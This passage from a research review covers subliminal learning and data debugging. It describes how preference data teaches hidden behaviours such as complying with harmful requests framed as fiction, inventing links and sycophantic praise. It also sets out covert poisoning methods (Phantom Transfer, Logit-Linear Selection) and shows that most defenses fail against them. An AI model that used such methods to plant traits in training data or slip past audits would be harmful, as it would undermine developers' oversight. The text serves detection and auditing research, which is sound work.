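Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a companion article, explains why this might work better than clustering embeddings. An embedding combines everything about an example into one vector, so a quiet feature has to compete with topic and format. A sparse autoencoder lets researchers examine one feature at a time. However, a single feature is often too narrow to describe a behavior, so Bhalla and colleagues first group features that tend to vary together. They then look for lessons as follows:

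1. For each training pair i and feature group m, calculate u_im, which measures how much more the features appear in the accepted answer than in the rejected one.
2. Group the training pairs, either by the features of their prompts or by the features that appear in either answer. The second version ignores which answer was accepted, because grouping pairs by the difference under test would be circular.
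3. For each group of pairs B, compare the average difference inside the group with the average outside it:

$$\Delta_{B,m}=\mathbb E_{i\in B}[u_{im}]-\mathbb E_{i\notin B}[u_{im}]$$

4. Rank the results by size, have a language model describe the groups, and check the descriptions by reading examples.

Suppose refusal features have an average difference of −0.5 in pairs about fictional crimes and 0.05 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.55, which suggests that the data will teach the model to refuse less when a request is framed as fiction. Subtracting the outside average helps because accepted answers may be longer throughout the dataset and so activate more features of every kind.

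Bhalla and colleagues applied both versions to Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and measured how the features of its answers changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes with pairs grouped by answer and 58% with pairs grouped by prompt.

The 90% figure comes from answers to Dolci's own prompts, so it doesn't mean the method will catch nine out of ten unexpected lessons. Grouping by answer mostly finds widespread features such as formatting, standard refusals and an assistant-like tone. The stranger lessons came from grouping by prompt, where a group often contains only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

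### Strange lessons in Dolci

In one group of pairs, the accepted answers complied with harmful requests set in fictional worlds, such as one where "all real-world ethics are thrown out the window". In another, users asked for resources on sensitive subjects and the model learned to provide more links, which were almost always invented. Other pairs rewarded praise for users who asked profound-sounding but meaningless questions about physics, and others taught the model to name the benchmark a question came from. Goodfire also describes a group of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. The accepted answers described the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were polite refusals.

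Nobody would think to test for these behaviors. Ordinary sycophancy tests wouldn't have revealed the physics problem either, because the model's scores on them barely changed during DPO.

Training on Dolci increased all of these behaviors, which confirms that inspecting the data can predict what a model will learn, but doesn't show that the identified pairs caused the changes. For the four behaviors other than harmful compliance, Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the increase and reported the most successful one for each. On average, these interventions reduced the behaviors, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links, where it was still incomplete. Some of the interventions act on a feature throughout the dataset, so their success wouldn't show that a particular group of pairs was the cause.

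Removing the matching pairs didn't stop DPO from increasing the fan fiction behavior, so a convincing cluster can still give an incomplete explanation. Goodfire says the method identifies the specific clusters "responsible" for a behavior. The retraining results partly support this claim for harmful compliance, where filtering the data helped, but not for fan fiction or physics.

Goodfire also tested the method on a planted behavior. The researchers altered 5% of the training data so that answers mentioned goblins, and the model then mentioned them in about half of its answers on one set of test prompts. Goodfire reports that the method could both find and remove the habit. But in the experiment that Bhalla and colleagues describe, the researchers took the goblin direction from separate examples written to show the trait. That experiment tested whether they could remove a known behavior,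 not whether they could discover an unknown one. A search for the word "goblin" would also have found the altered data.

### Testing a cluster's name

Even an accurate description of a cluster may not match what the vectors measure. Bhalla and colleagues trained linear probes to detect one kind of formatting each, such as bold text, and then excluded from training the tokens that each probe flagged. This also reduced other kinds of formatting, including tables and emojis, so the probes seem to have detected formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but reduced formatting less overall, perhaps because one feature covers only some uses of bold. In both cases, the researchers found the mismatch by training a model and measuring behaviors they hadn't targeted.

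Researchers should therefore test a cluster by retraining the model before they treat it as an explanation. Murray and colleagues tested their explanation of Tülu 3's false denials this way. Researchers could test a group of 260 preference pairs just as easily by removing the group, swapping the two answers in each pair, and comparing both results with the same changes to 260 random pairs.

A person or a language model still has to notice something odd about a cluster before choosing to test it. That is possible only if the examples visibly share something besides their format. Even if clustering isolated the number sequences that transmit a preference for owls, a reader would see only number sequences.

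## Can geometry detect a trait carried by data that looks unrelated to it?

In subliminal learning, the data shows no visible sign of the trait it transmits, so reading or clustering the data doesn't help detect the trait. But training on the data changes the student model's parameters in a way that produces the trait, so researchers have looked for signs of that change in the model's activations and gradients.

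### Number lists from an owl lover

The main experiment by Cloud and colleagues has become the standard test. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, followed it closely:

1. Give a model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which says that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
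3. Fine-tune the original model on 30,000 of these answers without the system prompt. This model is the student.
4. Ask the student questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", and count how often it names the teacher's animal.

Preference for the teacher's animal reliably rose. Llama 3.1 8B students named it almost every time.

Two controls in the earlier work suggest that the numbers don't encode the trait in a form that any model could learn. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect. Almost nothing transferred when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was a different model, Qwen, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues recount in *Phantom Transfer* (2026).

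Cloud and colleagues also failed to identify the trait by inspecting the text. They had language models judge the numbers, and they gave a model hundreds or thousands of examples in its prompt. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that subliminal learning was the hardest attack for AI investigators to detect.

### Why imitation moves the student toward the teacher

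Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the student needs to start from the same model as the teacher. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and learning the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. The student then imitates the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter.

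1. The teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately JΔ.
2. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, one gradient step with learning rate η moves its parameters by

$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

3. The dot product of the two movements can't be negative:

$$\Delta\cdot\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

A small step of imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher learned the trait through a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

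A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how data can carry a trait that looks unrelated to it. Both parameters start at zero. The model's preference for owls is a, and its output is the number a + b. Training a teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, so the teacher outputs 1. Training a student to output 1 raises both parameters equally, to 0.5. The student's preference for owls therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, although its training data contained only a number. If the student's output were b − a instead, training it to output 1 would lower a to −0.5 and reduce its preference for owls.

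The number 1 is unrelated to owls in either model. The training examples may therefore be alike in how they change the parameters rather than in their content. This is a reason to examine gradients as well as activations.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher network that recognizes handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that its training ignores. A student network is trained to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise, without any digits or labels. It still acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits.

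The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, which could be zero. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it holds only near the shared starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will keep moving toward the teacher over a long training run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) attributes the transfer in digit networks to gradient alignment that persists over many steps.

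The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment. A prompted teacher has the same parameters as the student, so Δ is zero. The theorem would apply more directly to a steered teacher, whose activations researchers shift by adding a fixed vector, because doing this at one layer is equivalent to changing a constant term in that layer. Whether a prompt acts like a fixed vector also matters for detection.

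### An audit before training

Hadley and Gultepe tried to find the trait in the data before training any student. They used both prompted and steered teachers. To steer a teacher toward an animal, they took the model's activation h just before it answered "Tell me about owls", for example, and subtracted the average over 55 animals:

$$v_{owl}=h_{owl}-\frac{1}{55}\sum_{a}h_a$$

They added this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers. They then gave the original model 512 examples from the steered teacher and 512 control examples from a model with no bias, and took the difference between the average activations on the two sets. This difference did not align with the animal's vector, and adding the difference to the model's activations didn't produce a coherent animal preference.

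Gradients worked better. For each dataset, Hadley and Gultepe averaged the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. In Gemma 2B, this average aligned with the vector of the correct animal, and steering with the average gradient moderately increased the model's preference for that animal. In Llama, the alignment was weaker and steering with the gradient had no coherent effect. When the teacher had been prompted instead of steered, neither activations nor gradients revealed the animal in either model.

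This pattern fits the theorem. Reading a list of numbers doesn't activate the model's representation of owls, but training the model to write the list can push its activations toward that representation.

Another experiment suggests that the link between numbers and animals is mostly accidental. A meaningful link would be a teacher model that prefers cats writing more nines because people say cats have nine lives. If such associations transmitted the trait, adding random noise to the models' weights should weaken the effect. Hadley and Gultepe added the same noise to the teacher and the student, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They tried only one version of this test and concede that it doesn't prove noise causes the effect in ordinary models.

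Even the successful gradient test required knowing the right direction in advance. Hadley and Gultepe translated the average gradient into the words most strongly associated with it, and none were animal words, so an auditor without a list of animal vectors would probably have learned nothing.

A search for the teacher's exact trait may also miss the trait that training strengthens most. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the log-probability of 30 possible answers in each category, such as colors or cities. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, training on numbers from a teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than "emerald". These larger gains were concentrated among similar traits, so an approximate direction might be good enough for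 an audit.

### Is there a signal when the teacher is prompted?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, did find a weak gradient signal with a prompted teacher. They compared numbers from a model prompted to love cats with clean numbers from the same model without that prompt, and calculated

$$\cos\big(g_{clean}-g_{teacher},\;v_{teacher}\big)$$

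where each g is an average gradient with respect to activations and v_teacher is the average shift that the cat prompt causes in the activations. A positive value means that a plain gradient step on the teacher's numbers pushes the activations further toward cats than a step on clean numbers does. The value was small but consistently positive.

The two gradient tests differ in several ways:

| | Hadley and Gultepe | Blank and colleagues |
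|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Token position | Average over the answer | Marker just before the answer |
| Baseline | None subtracted | Gradient on clean numbers |
| Direction | One animal compared with others | Shift caused by the teacher's prompt |
| Signal with a prompted teacher | None | Weak |

The baseline could matter a lot. Suppose all number lists produce a gradient component of 10 along one axis, and the trait adds 0.5 along another. The cosine between the total gradient and the trait axis is only 0.05, but subtracting the gradient on clean numbers raises it to 1.

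The choice of direction may matter even more. To steer a teacher, researchers add the animal vector itself. But a prompt changes the activations at every layer, and the resulting shift may not resemble the vector for a question about that animal. Blank and colleagues measured the shift from the prompt itself. Running both tests on the same models and data would show which of these differences explains the disagreement.

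Blank and colleagues also have causal evidence that one direction matters. When they removed v_teacher from a prompted teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. In students trained on unmodified data, undoing the shift along a single direction removed more than half of the trait. However, Hadley and Gultepe found that students of prompted teachers didn't shift along the animal's vector, and that training a single steering vector on the numbers didn't transfer the preference. The removal experiments are stronger evidence than the lack of a shift along the animal's vector, because a student could shift along the prompt's direction without shifting along that vector.

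If a vector explains the transfer, it also explains why the student usually has to be the same model as the teacher. Adding a cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats, but also incidentally changes the numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk about cats and leaves the changes to the numbers, which differ between models. Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's own trait vector made its biased numbers easier for it to predict, but adding the corresponding OLMo vectors to OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

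### Predicting whether the trait will transfer

The same account can be used to predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that when an animal's vector could change a model's stated preference, the preference for that animal usually transferred through numbers. In Qwen, the correlation was 0.75, and preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer. Zhao and Zhong similarly found that steering with one trait's prompt vector predicted which other traits would increase, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings. Both methods require someone to name the candidate traits.

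A forecast can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested a score that labels a data source safe or unsafe before training. Within one family of models, its AUROC was 0.94. But the score measured an alignment that one of the routes of transmission didn't depend on, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it would work in other models.

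Whether the trait transfers also depends on how the student is trained. Blank and colleagues found transfer only with LoRA and an optimizer that adapts each parameter's step size, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about LoRA. Later results contradict both papers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, and plain gradient descent transferred it once there were enough different examples.

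A dataset can therefore appear harmless in a small trial and still transmit the trait in a larger run. A score calculated without considering the training method can at best identify what a model might learn from the data.

Looking for the trait after training is easier. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and could often tell what the fine-tuning had been about. Hadley and Gultepe saw the same thing with steered teachers, where the words that best matched a student's shift were "cats" and its variants. With prompted teachers, the words were mostly meaningless. This comparison also requires training on the suspicious data first, and it shows what the model learned but not which examples it learned from.

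### Selecting ordinary data that teaches a trait

Some covert data does affect models other than the one that produced it. Logit-Linear Selection, a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues, creates such a dataset without writing any new text. It starts from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt x has an accepted answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. A teacher model scores each pair by how much a system prompt s, such as "You really love owls", raises its preference for the accepted answer:

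$$w=\big[\log p(y^+\mid x,s)-\log p(y^-\mid x,s)\big]-\big[\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the teacher's log-probabilities for the accepted and rejected answers are −20 and −21 without the system prompt, and −19 and −22 with it. The difference rises from 1 to 3, so the pair's score, w, is 2. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores, and the student trains on them with DPO.

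The name refers to an approximation with a geometric meaning. If the log-probability of an answer is roughly a dot product between a vector for the system prompt and a vector for the rest of the text, then

$$w\approx\big(\psi(s)-\psi(\varnothing)\big)\cdot\big(\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

where ∅ means no system prompt. The method therefore selects pairs whose difference points along a trait direction, much as projection difference does with activations. Each pair may differ only slightly in that direction, but thousands of them push the student the same way.

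In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the method to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for sycophancy or misalignment. The teacher was a small OLMo 2 model. Training on the selected pairs increased the intended trait compared with training on random pairs, and the effect transferred to unrelated models.

### Phantom Transfer

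Draganov and colleagues created data that carries a trait between different models by using ordinary questions and answers instead of number lists. In their attack, Phantom Transfer, they prompted a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer concisely. They then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target or that a language model judge found even slightly favorable to it. The remaining answers look harmless, such as "A software intermediary" as an explanation of an API. But other models trained on these answers, including GPT-4.1, often named the target as their favorite.

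They then tried to remove the remaining suspicious samples. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each defense. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defense | UK | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random 10% | 36% | 59% | 78% | 66% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 65% | 78% | 72% |
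| SPECTRE | 36% | 57% | 82% | 56% |
| Isolation forest | 32% | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Judge told how the attack works | 32% | 55% | 68% | 46% |
| Rewrite every answer | 52% | 22% | 24% | 32% |

The four defenses other than random removal look for unusual groups or outliers among embeddings. None reliably did better than random removal. With only about 50 questions per target, differences of ten points could easily be due to chance.

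This result is weaker evidence against geometry than it appears. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE are methods for separating a poisoned minority from a clean majority, but these datasets had no clean majority because every example came from the biased teacher. The embeddings also came from a separate text encoder, so the test shows little about the student's activations or gradients.

The judge that was told how the attack worked removed less than 6% of the samples from a fully tainted dataset. This could hardly have worked, because all the remaining samples were still tainted. In another experiment, the proportion of tainted examples mattered more than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000.

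The Phantom Transfer data may also contain visible signs of the trait. Rewriting the answers cut the effect by more than half for three of the four targets, so the wording seems to matter. One answer in the pro-UK data, about things people forget when planning a party, listed "bin liners", which an American would call "trash bags". Feng and colleagues report that follow-up investigations found subtle traces of this kind, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. This would explain how the trait transfers between models, since most models have learned the same associations with British wording.

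### Recovering the teacher's prompt

An auditor who doesn't know the trait needs a way to search for it. SALVE, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, searches for a system prompt that would explain the data. Let s* be the teacher's real prompt, and let s be any other. The expected loss of the original model on the teacher's answers is then

$$\mathcal L(s)=H^*+\mathbb E_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big]$$

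The first term, H*, is the randomness in the teacher's answers and doesn't depend on s. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero when s equals the real prompt, s*, so no other prompt explains the data better. Under mild conditions, none explains it equally well.

The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data and a perfect search, and nobody can check every possible prompt. SALVE approximates the search as follows:

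1. Replace the words of the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, and train these vectors to lower the loss on the data. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it describe the vectors in words.
3. Build the description one sentence at a time. In each round, try 64 continuations, measure the loss with each one as the system prompt, and keep the best four.

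Hu and colleagues tested this on numbers from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. In 18 of the 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the correct animal. One recovered prompt began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". With the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named the teacher's animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% with the real prompts and 4% with an empty one.

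Seven standard methods for optimizing prompts, including one in which a language model read examples and proposed explanations, never named the animal in 20 runs each. Several lowered the loss, but with strings of gibberish. An earlier method that, like SALVE, asks the model to describe a soft prompt succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, so the description step matters most, and SALVE's sentence-by-sentence search adds little in this test.

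SALVE also identified the trait in datasets that didn't transmit it through ordinary fine-tuning. Two Llama models barely changed when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned them this way, but SALVE still recovered prompts that named the animal. The Llama students acquired the preference when the researchers changed the training method, for instance by adjusting only the vectors that represent input tokens.

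For the preference data, they ran SALVE three times on each of five student models. Another language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how training might change the student's behavior. For almost every student, at least one run produced a prompt from which the guessing model often identified the trait. Its success rate was almost always near zero on random preference pairs, which served as a control to check that the method doesn't produce sinister descriptions regardless of the dataset.

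The recovered prompts can still mislead. One recovered from the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, but also a claim to be "very judgmental about carbs". Because a single prompt can describe only so much, SALVE may find the strongest trait in a dataset and miss the others. The tests also used only datasets in which the researchers had planted a trait.

SALVE succeeds where the average gradient failed partly because it takes many steps. The average gradient on the original model describes only the first small change that training would make. SALVE keeps adjusting its vectors until they explain the data well, then uses the model to interpret them, so no one has to supply a list of animals.

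### A tainted dataset and its responsible examples

SALVE and the gradient audits combine evidence from hundreds or thousands of examples. They can suggest that a dataset is tainted, but this is much easier than identifying which examples are responsible. Suppose some score is higher on tainted examples than on clean ones by an average of d standard deviations, and that scores are independent and normally distributed. The AUROC for telling the average of n tainted examples from the average of n clean ones is

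$$\mathrm{AUROC}_n=\Phi\big(d\sqrt{n/2}\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 0.05, the AUROC for single examples is 0.51, barely better than chance. For averages of 10,000 examples, it is 0.9998. With the same score, removing the highest-scoring half of a dataset that is half tainted would eliminate only about 51% of the tainted examples.

Averaging also makes irrelevant differences easier to detect. If the suspicious lists are slightly longer than the clean ones, a large enough sample will reveal that difference too. The clean reference data therefore has to match the suspicious data in every respect except the trait.

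The direct evidence on individual examples comes from *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), which compares gradient cosine similarity, a contrastive version of it, and EK-FAC on three models. Each method identified the responsible data for some combinations of model and preference but not for others, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences. An auditor therefore can't yet tell in advance whether gradient attribution will work.

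The study's baseline shows that the signal may be spread unevenly over the data. Divergence tokens are the places where teachers with different biases would write different things. If an owl lover and a cat lover would both continue a list with 362, but the owl lover would then write 711 and the cat lover 144, only the second number helps identify who wrote the list. Earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues found that these tokens, though a small fraction of the data, account for most of the trait's transfer to the student. But finding them requires access to teachers with other biases, which someone who downloads a dataset usually won't have.

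A recovered prompt could provide a substitute. Once SALVE has proposed a prompt s, an auditor could score each example by how much s raises the probability of its answer:

$$w_i=\log p(y_i\mid x_i,s)-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

This is Logit-Linear Selection without a rejected answer. The auditor could then remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing examples at random. If the trait is spread over nearly all the examples, this filtering would probably fail, as it did for most behaviors in OLMo 3.

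When one teacher wrote the whole dataset, an auditor may not need to identify individual examples, because the sensible response is to discard the dataset or generate new answers with a different model. Identifying them matters more when the dataset is a mixture. Hu and colleagues report that SALVE can recover a trait from subliminal data mixed with unrelated data, but an auditor can't tell from the recovered prompt which part of the mixture is responsible. If the developer knows where each part came from, running SALVE on each source separately could narrow the search without scoring individual examples.
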